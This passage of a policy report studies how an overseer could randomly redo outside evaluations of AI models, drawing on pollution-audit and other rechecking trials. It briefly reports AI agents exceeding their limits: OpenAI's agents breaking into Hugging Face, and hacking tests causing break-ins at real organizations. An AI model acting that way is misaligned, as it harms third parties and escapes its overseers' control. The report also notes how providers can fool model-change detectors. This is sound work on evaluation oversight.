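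In *Log Probability Tracking*, Chauvin and colleagues send a model the letter "x" and record the probabilities it gives to the most likely next tokens. These probabilities vary a little between requests, so the method compares averages. The researchers tested it on 290 slightly altered copies of five small models. The method scored 0.915 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of changed from unchanged models. Checking one endpoint every hour would cost about 14 cents a year.

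Nobody knows how many of the 37 changes the method flagged on real endpoints were genuine. When the researchers asked, two hosting companies declined to give details and two others didn't reply. The method found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Only 23 percent of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, return the probabilities the method needs. A company could also recognize the test requests and answer them with the old model.

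The method in the later paper, by Chauvin and colleagues, needs only the text of the answers. It uses prompts for which two candidates for the next word are almost equally likely, so even a tiny change in the weights can change which one the model picks. The method scored 0.9 overall and 0.87 for models fine-tuned for just one step. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year. But these figures come from models with at most 9 billion parameters, and the researchers found suitable prompts for only 78 percent of 131 commercial endpoints.

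Both methods compare a model with its own past, so the overseer or evaluator has to start recording at the time of the original test. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, instead checks answers against the weights of the model that the company claims to serve. It looks for companies that secretly send some requests to a cheaper model. It calculates how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it, adjusts for ordinary differences in settings that affect all the answers, and counts the answers that are still very surprising.

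On 26 endpoints that the researchers judged honest, *API-TAIL* raised false alarms at most 6.9 percent of the time. When 10 percent of 200 requests went to a substitute, it detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It did worst in the case most relevant to redoing evaluations, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. There it never detected a 10 percent substitution, even with 400 requests, though it detected the same release from another provider 69 percent of the time with 200. An overseer might therefore miss the kind of small update that an evaluator would blame for a gap between the two tests.

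The test also requires the weights of the claimed model, and an overseer with those weights could run the evaluation on them directly. Without them, the overseer can use the two cheaper methods to check whether a model stays the same between the evaluation and the redo. If these methods detect a change, the overseer won't know whether it affected the model's ability to hack. To find out, the overseer would have to ask the developer for the old version and test it.

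## What happened where work was randomly redone

No overseer yet redoes AI evaluations at random, so evidence on how evaluators would respond must come from other kinds of work. The best evidence is from a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, in which pollution auditors faced a 20 percent chance of a recheck, the same rate as in the invented example.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat that could cause heavy pollution have had to hire a private auditor. The auditor visits in three seasons each year, measures air and water pollutants, and reports to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) explains that before the trial, regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that these reports were unreliable. An honest audit of a textile factory, the most common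 type in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800 at the time. Factories said they paid 24,000 rupees on average, and a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

The regulator could decertify an auditor for filing inaccurate reports. But it thought the audits were useless for enforcement, so it gave them only a cursory review.

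In 2009, Duflo, her colleagues and the regulator began a two-year trial of a new system. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at 45,000 rupees per audit |
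| Rechecks | None that auditors knew of | 20 percent of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | None in 2009, then 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit in 2010 |

Staff from engineering colleges did the rechecks, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. They measured the same pollutants in the same places with the same methods. Repeating the standard method was enough in Gujarat because it worked well when auditors actually used it.

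Auditors knew about the rechecks from the start, but in 2009 there was no penalty for failing one. In 2010, the researchers scored auditors by how far their readings differed from the rechecks. They paid the most accurate half 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The results for particulate matter, which includes soot and dust, show how the auditors cheated.

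| Particulate matter | Share of auditors' readings | Share of rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system, above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Old system, at 75 to 100 percent of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| New system, at 75 to 100 percent of the limit | 39% | 14% |

Auditors under the old system usually reported that a factory had only just met the standard. The rechecks found readings scattered far above and below the limit, so Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors were making numbers up rather than accurately reporting on factories that had cleaned up just enough to pass.

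Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings under the old system falsely showed that a factory complied. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. About three in ten factories in each group filed no audit report, but adjusting for this barely changed the result.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at factories in the new system than at those in the old one. So the improvement can't have come only from hiring more honest firms. Extra income doesn't explain it either, because a firm with more money could have done better work for all its clients.

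About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. The improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This makes sense because the regulator threatened to close factories or cut off their power in over 70 percent of cases when pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent when it was less than one and a half times the limit.

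The size of the drop is less certain than the change in reporting. A few factories under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping these reduces the estimated drop to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the readings were real, because the same factories had polluted heavily before.

### Was it the rechecks?

The trial can't show how much the rechecks achieved by themselves, because every factory in the new system got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depended on one another. If factories had still chosen their auditors, auditors would still have benefited from a reputation for leniency, even with rechecks. And if auditors had been paid more without rechecks, they could have kept the money and gone on inventing numbers.

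Some evidence hints at the effects of the separate parts, though none of it comes from a randomized comparison. Auditors under the new system reported more pollution from the start of 2009, before failing a recheck had any stated consequence. Reported pollution then declined during the year, probably because factories were cleaning up. When accuracy pay began in 2010, it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system, which suggests that the pay had its own effect.

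Auditors who had recently had a client rechecked without notice under the old system became more accurate at other factories under that system, perhaps because they realized that rechecks were now possible everywhere. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative, but it is the closest the trial comes to isolating the effect of a recheck.

### Why the bonus was too small

The accuracy pay was probably too small to deter an auditor from skipping the work. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost about 26,000 rupees more per audit: 6,000 for travel and 20,000 for collecting and analyzing samples. The most an auditor could lose by being inaccurate was 17,500 rupees, the difference between the highest and lowest rates. An auditor that invented every reading would still have come out 8,500 rupees ahead per audit, even if it was certain to end up in the bottom quarter.

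The pay also depended on rank. If every auditor had invented its readings, half of them would still have received the top rate.

The bonus could have deterred smaller shortcuts. An auditor that could save 10,000 rupees by skipping some laboratory tests would have lost money if doing so dropped it from the top half to the bottom quarter. But the bonus can't explain why auditors took samples at all, so they must have had other reasons.

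The firms may have feared losing work. In 2010, 27 firms filed 164 reports under the new system, or about six each. A firm that invented everything would have gained about 51,000 rupees a year, after allowing for the lower rate of pay. If an honest audit cost 40,000 rupees and paid 45,000 on average, a firm that did all its audits honestly would have earned about 30,000 rupees a year. Being dropped from a two-year trial was therefore a fairly weak threat. Decertification was a stronger threat because the firm would also have lost its ordinary clients.

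A simpler explanation is that auditors had less reason to lie. The factory no longer chose or paid them, so they gained nothing from a flattering report unless the factory bribed them. Professional pride may also have mattered more once the fee covered the cost of the work. The trial doesn't show how much each motive mattered, and an AI overseer that copied only the rechecks might lose most of the benefit.

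The hypothetical AI evaluator can save 60 percent of the cost of an honest evaluation by shirking, so its temptation is similar to that of the Gujarat auditor, who can save about 65 percent.

### One score for a year's work

In the invented example, the AI overseer fines an evaluator for each flag. The researchers in Gujarat instead gave each auditor one accuracy score that decided its pay for every audit. An auditor with six factories and three visits to each could expect three or four rechecks a year and had only about a 2 percent chance of getting none, so one that invented all its readings couldn't expect to avoid a recheck.

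An AI overseer could do the same by setting the fee for all 40 evaluations based on the average unexplained gap in the eight it redoes. The highest and lowest fees would have to differ by more than $60,000 per evaluation to deter total shirking. The overseer wouldn't have to prove that the evaluator was at fault in any one case, which is difficult with noisy tests. But an average would do little to deter an evaluator from shirking once or twice a year, and it would punish evaluators that happened to test models on which results vary widely.

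A pattern across many reports can reveal cheating even when no single report does. An overseer could look for reported scores that bunch just below the level that would count as dangerous, then check whether the redone scores bunch there too. It could also copy the secret rechecks by quietly redoing some evaluations left out of the penalty scheme. Without that comparison, it wouldn't know whether small gaps between reported and redone scores under the scheme meant the penalties had worked or evaluators had been honest all along.

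The Gujarat trial lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effects might weaken over time, for example if the people doing the rechecks began colluding with auditors. They tentatively put the total cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefit from cleaner air and water at $7,300, but these estimates rest on strong assumptions.

### Random inspections that did little

Another experiment by the same researchers, with the same regulator, gave a less encouraging result. In Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, the regulator's inspectors visited factories directly instead of rechecking auditors. The sample was 960 factories, according to a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials of social policies. The researchers doubled the inspection rate for some factories and required the regulator to assign the extra visits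 at random.

Factories with extra inspections only slightly increased their compliance. In an early analysis for the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that extra teams of recently retired regulatory staff raised the average number of inspections per factory from about two a year to four. The regulator cited these factories for more violations and threatened more of them with closure, but their pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could have been chance.

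One explanation is that the extra inspections went to the wrong factories. When the regulator chose which factories to inspect, half got less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to pollute most could get ten. Using a model fitted to the experiment, the 2018 paper estimates that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. An earlier version (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2014) estimated that the average inspection cost a factory about half as much in the group with extra random visits as in the comparison group. Random visits were less likely to find the extreme polluters that the regulator punishes heavily.

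This is a serious objection to random sampling. If an AI overseer could predict shirking as well as Gujarat's regulator could predict heavy pollution, its eight random redos would be less useful than three it chose itself.

A new overseer probably couldn't do this, at least at first, because it would have no past inspections to draw on. The regulator had inspected many of these factories before, and a factory that makes the same product with the same equipment is likely to be dirty year after year. A "not found" from an evaluator who didn't try hard enough also rarely looks suspicious.

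Random redos would gradually give the overseer a record of each evaluator's gaps. After a few years, it could use that record to choose some redos and keep choosing the rest at random. The random ones would still be useful even if the overseer became good at targeting, since experience may not give it good enough information. The 2018 paper also found that Gujarat's regulator had poor information about pollution despite its experience.

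How directly a check leads to a penalty may matter just as much. The early report attributes the inspections' weak effect to sanctions still being several steps away. A factory caught by an inspector might get a warning letter and keep polluting. In the audit trial's second year, a poor score directly reduced an auditor's fee. An AI overseer whose flags led only to long correspondence would probably get results closer to those of the inspections.

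### Calling donors back

A telephone fundraiser who earns more for each person who agrees to give can increase their pay by falsely claiming that someone agreed. Their employer can check by calling back some of the people who supposedly agreed. *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) varied how often a call center made these checks to see whether employees cheated more when they were less likely to get caught.

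A significant fraction of employees responded to changes in monitoring. Nagin and colleagues call such people "rational cheaters", who shirk whenever they expect to gain more than they lose. The deterrence condition assumes that evaluators behave this way. But a substantial proportion of employees didn't respond, and whether employees responded was related to how well they felt their employer treated them.

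The results suggest that an overseer can set its sampling rate too low without noticing for a while. Suppose half of all AI evaluators (an invented share) would shirk whenever it paid and the rest never would. If the overseer cut the sampling rate from 20 to 5 percent and left the penalty at $462,000, only the first half would start to shirk. The overseer would still get good work from the rest, and might take that as evidence that the lower rate was enough.

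The overseer could find out by running a similar experiment. For example, it could tell some evaluators that 10 percent of their work would be redone and others that 30 percent would be, then compare the gaps between original and redone results. If the gaps were about the same, the overseer could save money by checking less. The experiment would need many evaluators, though, and there are few at the moment.

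The link between cheating and how employees felt about their employer is only a correlation. Good treatment may make people more honest, or people who cheat may be more inclined to complain. Still, the link gives an overseer some reason, besides the risk of punishing honest work, to hear an evaluator's explanation before imposing a penalty.

Checking one part of a job can also make people neglect the parts nobody checks. *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* reports a field experiment in which researchers hired students to identify euro coins and checked the quality of some students' work. Monitoring improved quality only when mistakes carried harsh penalties, but it made students substantially less punctual whether or not the penalties were harsh. About 10 percent of participants stole, and monitoring had no effect on theft.

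Sorting coins is very different from testing AI models, and the students had no professional reputation to protect. But an AI evaluator whose penalties depended only on a gap in scores could react similarly. It might put its effort into raising the score and spend less time describing odd behavior that no one had asked it to look for, and a redo that compared only scores wouldn't reveal this.

### Rescreening negative smears

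Medical laboratories face a problem closer to testing for rare abilities. To screen for cervical cancer, a worker looks through a microscope for abnormal cells on a slide. Most slides are negative, so a tired or lazy screener who calls a slide negative without looking properly will usually be right.

US federal rules require laboratories to rescreen at least 10 percent of the slides that screeners have called negative. According to PathologyOutlines, a reference site for pathologists, the 10 percent applies to each screener's negative slides, so a laboratory can't leave one screener unchecked. The laboratory picks some slides at random and adds, where possible, slides from patients with a higher risk of cancer. Screeners aren't supposed to know which slides the laboratory will pick. A laboratory with only one screener is exempt because nobody else there could do the second reading.

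The laboratory must finish rescreening a slide before it reports the result, so the patient benefits if the second reader finds something the first missed. An AI overseer could also redo an evaluation before the model is released, but the developer would have to delay the release for several weeks. Finding a dangerous ability after the release would help less, especially if anyone could already download the model.

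A proposed New York State standard from the Clinical Laboratory Evaluation Program (2016) would count rechecked slides toward the limit on how many slides a rescreener may examine. A laboratory therefore couldn't add rechecks to a full day's work, which would make the second reading as rushed as the first. An AI overseer could similarly limit how many redos each of its experts handles.

A random 10 percent sample will include only about a tenth of the misses, however carefully laboratories rescreen it. In an invented example, a screener calls 6,000 slides negative in a year, and 30 of them are misses. The laboratory rescreens 600 slides, which include three misses on average. If the second reader notices 80 percent of misses, the laboratory corrects two or three of the 30. The other patients benefit only if rescreening makes the screener more careful.

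The same sample is better at finding a careless screener. Suppose a colleague examines the same number of slides but misses 90 instead of 30. Rescreening would find 7.2 of the colleague's misses in an average year, compared with 2.4 for the careful screener. If the laboratory investigates anyone with six or more misses found by rescreening, it will catch the careless screener about 72 percent of the time and wrongly suspect the careful one about 4 percent of the time.

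These percentages are close to d and f in the AI example, but getting them takes 600 rechecks. An overseer that redoes eight evaluations a year can learn much less about an evaluator from whether the redos find rare abilities.

Screeners also take tests on slides with known answers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a screener who keeps failing has to stop screening until they have had more training and scored at least 90 percent on a 20-slide test. A laboratory that doesn't make sure its screeners take the tests, or doesn't act when they fail, can lose both its permission to do this work and its payments from Medicare, the public health insurance program.

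Attaching the heaviest consequences to these tests makes sense because a wrong answer on a known slide is much clearer evidence than a disagreement between two readers. But screeners who know they are being tested will take extra care, so a good score shows that they can find abnormal cells but is little evidence of how carefully they look during routine work. Planted cases for AI evaluators avoid this problem as long as the evaluators can't recognize them.

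### Asking whether the interview happened

Survey interviewers sometimes make up interviews they never conducted. Survey organizations can catch them by contacting some of the respondents again, a check that Biemer and Stokes studied in 1989. The second interviewer can ask whether anyone came, and perhaps repeat a few questions whose answers shouldn't have changed, without going through the whole questionnaire.

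An interviewer who skips a visit may be able to guess how a typical household would answer, but the household can still tell a re-interviewer that nobody visited. Re-interviews therefore avoid the guessing problem that makes it hard to catch an evaluator who reports "not found" without searching properly. Some respondents forget a real visit, but an organization can ask someone else in the household before it accuses the interviewer.

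Random checks are more likely to catch interviewers who fabricate more of their interviews. In a hypothetical example, an interviewer hands in 50 interviews and the organization checks five at random. If 25 are fabricated, the check will include at least one of them 97 percent of the time. If only five are, the chance is 42 percent. Once the organization finds one, it can contact the other 45 households, so even an interviewer who fabricated only five risks having all of them discovered.

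An AI overseer could borrow both ideas. The computers that run a model usually keep a record of the requests they receive, which the overseer could compare with the evaluator's own logs. Asking the company that runs those computers for its record is a bit like asking a household whether anybody visited, and it costs far less than a redo. The overseer would have to be careful if that company was also the developer, which may prefer not to expose a "not found" result that suits it. After confirming one false record, the overseer could check the records of the evaluator's other 39 evaluations.

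Like the evaluator's own logs, though, these records wouldn't show whether it had worked hard on its prompts.

### Which case is most like an AI evaluation?

The table compares the four kinds of rechecked work with an AI test for a rare ability. It leaves out the random inspections in Gujarat because they checked factories, not someone else's work.

| Work that was redone | Sampling rate | Can a shirker guess the right answer? | Does the thing measured stay the same? | Penalty |
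|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution audits | 20% | Seldom, because readings varied widely | Roughly, over about ten days | Up to 17,500 rupees per audit, and possibly decertification |
| Calls to donors | Varied by the researchers | No, because the donor knows what happened | Mostly, though donors can change their minds | Set by the employer |
| Negative smears | At least 10% | Usually | Yes, the laboratory keeps the slide | Closer supervision, with a ban for repeatedly failing known-answer tests |
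| Survey interviews | Set by the survey organization | No, if the respondent remembers | Yes, for the fact of the visit | Set by the employer |
| AI test for a rare ability (invented terms) | 20% | Usually | Only if the developer keeps a snapshot | $462,000 per flag, or far more if there is rarely anything to find |

The AI test is most like smear screening, because most results are negative in both. A stored slide is also much like a stored model, since a second reader can examine exactly what the first one saw.

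The audits are more like AI evaluation in who pays. A developer that hires an outside evaluator and hopes for "not found" is in much the same position as a factory that hires its own auditor. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* says it is reasonable to assume that similar reforms, suitably adapted, would produce similar results in other third-party audit markets, but Duflo and colleagues note in the 2013 study that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

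The caution seems right for tests of rare abilities, because violations were so common in Gujarat. Suppose an auditor always reported that particulate matter was within the limit, and got four rechecks a year. With 59 percent of factories above the limit, all four rechecks would match the auditor's reports only about 3 percent of the time. If just 5 percent of factories had been above it, all four would have matched 81 percent of the time. It would then have been much harder to cut false reports by 80 percent with the same rechecks.

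Some AI evaluations resemble the pollution audits, especially those that report a score on a few hundred tasks, since scores are harder to guess than verdicts. The overseer can average over many tasks, as the researchers in Gujarat averaged over nine pollutants. With a stored snapshot, it can also repeat the measurement more exactly than is possible at a factory, where pollution changes from day to day. An overseer trying random redos would be most likely to see an effect with these evaluations.

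## Who could redo AI evaluations, with what powers and at what cost

Whoever redoes evaluations needs access to the model, money for the rerun and the power to impose a consequence on the evaluator. No existing body clearly has all three, mainly because governments have written their rules for companies that build models, not for the people who test them.

| Candidate overseer | Can it get the model? | Who would pay? | Can it penalize a shirking evaluator? |
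|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Yes, by law | Probably the EU | Only if the evaluator is part of the developer |
| UK AISI and its US counterpart | If the developer agrees | Taxpayers | No |
| A state or federal licensing scheme | Depends on the law | Unsettled | Possibly, by withdrawing a license |
| A body run by evaluators | If the developer agrees | Members or donors | Yes, if members sign up to it |
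| Evaluators embedded at a developer | Yes, on agreed terms | The developer or donors | No, but some can publish what they find |

### The European Commission

The European Commission has the strongest right of access to a model. According to its *Article 92* page, the EU's AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU, or to check whether the developer is following the Act if the documents the office has requested don't settle the matter. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. The office can hire independent experts for the evaluation, and developers that refuse access face fines.

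The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It lets the Commission ask for the weights, the source code and everything that the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would show what the Commission was doing. This helps with redos because a developer that can't see which test is being repeated can't warn the evaluator.

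It is less clear that the Commission could choose evaluations by lottery. Every request for access has to state its purpose and reasons, and a model's being drawn at random doesn't show that the developer's documents were insufficient. A random redo might instead count as an investigation of serious risks. Article 92 lists an alert from a scientific panel as a particular reason to investigate, but doesn't seem to require one. A developer could still dispute the request.

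The Commission also lacks power over outside evaluators. Suppose a firm makes only a token effort to find an ability in a developer's model and reports "not found", and the Commission then finds it. The Commission could fine the developer if it had broken the Act, and in urgent cases could keep the model off the market, but couldn't use these powers to fine the firm. If the developer had tested its own model, any fine would fall on the company that made the token effort.

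Fining developers could still affect outside evaluators indirectly. A developer that expected to be fined for its evaluator's mistakes would have a reason to demand a bond from the evaluator or redo some evaluations itself, but only if the Commission checked often enough.

The Commission doesn't have an explicit rule against shirking by its own experts either. The regulation lets it end an appointment if an expert loses its independence, fails to protect secrets or turns out not to meet the criteria for the job. The Commission can also hire experts through ordinary procurement, where a contract could presumably include a penalty for weak effort.

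### Government institutes and licensing schemes

UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, have staff who know how to elicit abilities from models. But they test models by agreement with developers, and neither can fine an evaluator. They could do the reruns for an overseer with more legal power.

The main U.S. proposal for giving someone that power is to license evaluators. Fathom calls the licensed groups independent verification organizations. CNBC reports that they are a key part of the FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026. California's governor has also signed two bills involving such organizations, and one of the bills creates a state registry of AI auditors.

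The government can take away an evaluator's license or place on a registry, and the evaluator could then lose all its clients. For a firm with few assets, this would be a stronger penalty than a fine, but it would have the same weaknesses as any rule that ends a contract after a few flags. A licensing law would also have to give the overseer access to models and list weak effort as a ground for withdrawal. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, supports government oversight because evaluators that depend on AI companies for revenue might start "rubber-stamping stuff".

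State schemes may not last. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz discusses a leaked draft of a federal bill, written by Anthropic, that would override much state law.

### A body for checking evaluators

Evaluators could set up an overseer themselves. They already have an industry group, the AI Evaluator Forum, and NPR reports that several organizations have adopted AEF-1, a standard for the conditions they work under. Members could agree by contract to random redos and penalties, so the group could punish shirking without a new law, though it would need one to make developers hand over models. Members would also be judging competitors or friends, in a field that Freedman puts at a few dozen organizations worldwide.

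*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest existing proposal. It recommends that policymakers create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The paper also recommends that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for independent checks on the quality of audits. Its executive summary doesn't call for redoing a random share of evaluations, but such a nonprofit could do so if it also had access to the models.

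No scheme for randomly redoing AI evaluations seems to be in operation anywhere.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. On September 29, the White House presented a one-page voluntary accord in which six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The accord leaves each company responsible for its own safety and creates no overseer that could redo an evaluator's work.

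Anthropic's first partner for embedded evaluation was Faculty, a part of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and Accenture also helps promote Anthropic's products to businesses.

METR followed in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data or the model's architecture. Anthropic can remove narrowly defined secrets from METR's reports but can't veto its findings, and METR can publicly object to the removals.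 Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier of access need its approval to publish.

OpenAI named its four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro reports that one of them, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of its models' alignment. That is fairly close to re-performance, but OpenAI and Transluce agreed on the subject beforehand, so it isn't a random check. METR has more freedom. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let METR set its own priorities and run elicitation experiments on one large training run, within limits OpenAI has agreed to.

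Critics think these arrangements fall well short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they can talk to. (The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI.) A researcher quoted by NPR said that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

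OpenAI had also fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they thought they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whatever the reason, employees who worry about being fired are less likely to tell an overseer that an evaluation was rushed.

Evaluators embedded in an AI company could do some of an overseer's work. For example, a METR team inside Anthropic could pick a few of the company's evaluations at random and redo them with better methods. The team couldn't impose fines, but it could publish the difference between its results and the company's, which a company might dislike more than a $462,000 fine.

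It would be harder for one team to redo evaluations at several companies. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* describes talks in which the companies, worried about trade secrets, considered barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. An overseer subject to the same rule would need a separate team for every developer. Separate teams aren't inevitable, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the same exercise for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

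### What a year of redos would cost

In the invented example, the $1.2 million for redos adds 30 percent to the $4 million that a year of honest evaluations costs. If two of the eight redos showed a large gap, and each needed two more reruns at $100,000 each to find the cause, the cost of redos would rise to $1.6 million, or 40 percent.

Published costs for real evaluations of AI agents are scarce and usually cover only computing. ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra cost about $17,000 or $26,000, depending on the harness. Ten attempts at UK AISI's simulated network attack can use a billion tokens, which would cost $5,000 at an invented price of $5 per million. On these figures, computing would use less than a fifth of the $150,000 for a redo, leaving the rest to pay skilled people.

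Labor costs vary far more. Apollo Research, another of OpenAI's assessors, is sending six people for four months. At an invented rate of $25,000 per person per month, that would cost $600,000, four times the $150,000 cost of a redo in the example. At the same rate, $150,000 would pay for about five months of one expert's time plus computing. That seems enough to redo a hacking test with better prompts and tools, but not to investigate broadly whether a model is working against its developer.

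Large AI companies could afford these sums. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each company pay 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, roughly $10 million to $50 million, into a shared fund. Even $10 million would cover 66 redos. The fund, rather than the companies, would choose and pay the assessors. An overseer would need the same independence from developers, because picking evaluations at random is of little use if the developer can choose who redoes them.

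Anthropic has also written that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Outside evaluators now rely heavily on donors. METR said in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It can probably afford to have its work redone, but a smaller nonprofit might not be able to.

### When there are only a few evaluations

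Random sampling may miss the few evaluations that matter most. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* page lists six model evaluation reports from April 2025 to September 2026. If an overseer had redone each evaluation with a probability of 20 percent, it would have had a 26 percent chance of redoing none of them. If one of the six had contained a serious miss, the overseer would have had an 80 percent chance of skipping it.

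In theory, deterrence is no weaker for an evaluator that does one evaluation a year than for one that does 40, because the deterrence condition applies to each evaluation separately. But an evaluator that does two a year can hardly judge whether the overseer is sampling at the rate it promised. Even if the rate were 20 percent, the evaluator would have a 41 percent chance of going two years without a redo. It might also be unable to pay a $462,000 penalty out of two fees. A single public lottery for all evaluators would make the sampling rate easier to check, since each could see how often the overseer redid the others' work.

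**Redoing every high-stakes evaluation** is the simplest way to avoid missing an important one. Suppose five of the 40 evaluations in the example concern abilities that could kill many people. Redoing all five costs $750,000. If the budget stays at $1.2 million, the overseer can redo only three of the other 35, which raises the smallest penalty that deters shirking on those to about $1.1 million. To keep redoing 20 percent of the others, the overseer would need 12 redos in total, costing $1.8 million.

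The extra $600,000 seems worth paying for abilities that dangerous. A second competent test is useful even if the evaluator was honest, because honest evaluators also miss things. But the evaluator may try less hard if it knows someone else will repeat the work, so the overseer still needs a penalty. If only one in 20 of these models has the ability, the penalty must be about $1.8 million even though the overseer redoes every test.

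**Sampling tasks within evaluations** spreads the checks across more evaluations. Instead of redoing all 20 tasks in eight evaluations, the overseer could redo four random tasks in each of the 40, which is also 160 tasks. But the overseer would have to pay to set up more models. Suppose setup accounts for $50,000 of the $150,000 cost of redoing an evaluation, and each task costs $5,000. Redoing four tasks then costs $70,000 per evaluation, so the $1.2 million needed to redo eight evaluations in full would cover only 17 of the 40.

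Whether this is better depends on how many of the tasks would reveal the missed ability.

| Method (invented costs, budget of $1.2 million) | Chance of redoing a revealing task if 5 of 20 are revealing | Chance if only 1 of 20 is |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 tasks in 8 evaluations | 20% | 20% |
| 4 tasks in 17 evaluations | 31% | 9% |
| 4 tasks in all 40 evaluations, with setup at $10,000 | 72% | 20% |

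The last row might be realistic for an overseer that is permanently based inside the developer and whose tools already work on the company's systems. Such an overseer could check every evaluation for the same money. But scores on single tasks vary a lot by chance, so a large gap on four tasks should lead to a full redo, not directly to a penalty.

The overseer could also sample from tests of earlier versions of a model, not just those done right before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version is insufficient because some of the worst risks arise while the company is using a model internally. If evaluators test earlier versions too, the overseer will have more evaluations to sample and could redo some of them before a model is in wide use.

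### Can the overseer do better than the evaluator?

A government office with every legal power it needs could still be worse at writing prompts than the evaluator it checks. Its reruns would then find nothing, and evaluators who hadn't tried hard enough would look honest. The people who could write better prompts mostly work for developers or other evaluators. METR, one of those evaluators, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that experts will probably have crossed paths professionally with the people they assess.

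Independence rules can make the shortage worse. The Commission must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the past 12 months. This is sensible, but it counts against some of the most experienced evaluators, including those who now work at Anthropic and OpenAI.

Having AI do more of the reruns would save labor, but someone would have to check the results. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated, with six days on site. There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

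However, an overseer can do better than the original evaluator just by having more time, even without more talented people. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra before the model's release, although the AEF-1 standard says that evaluators often need at least 20. An equally skilled team with 20 days could easily find more. Because SecureBio disclosed its shortage of time, such a gap would be evidence that OpenAI had allowed too little time, not that SecureBio had shirked.

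The overseer could also hire one evaluator to redo another's work, choosing at random from those with no recent connection to the developer. To check the quality of the reruns, the overseer could plant cases with known results among them, as it would to check the original evaluators.

### Refusals and accidents

Outside the EU, a developer can refuse to let an overseer redo an evaluation, and it may have a good reason. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations of its models from July 23, 2026, in a summer when tests at more than one company had led to break-ins at real organizations. An overseer that had randomly selected a hacking evaluation to redo that week would have had to wait.

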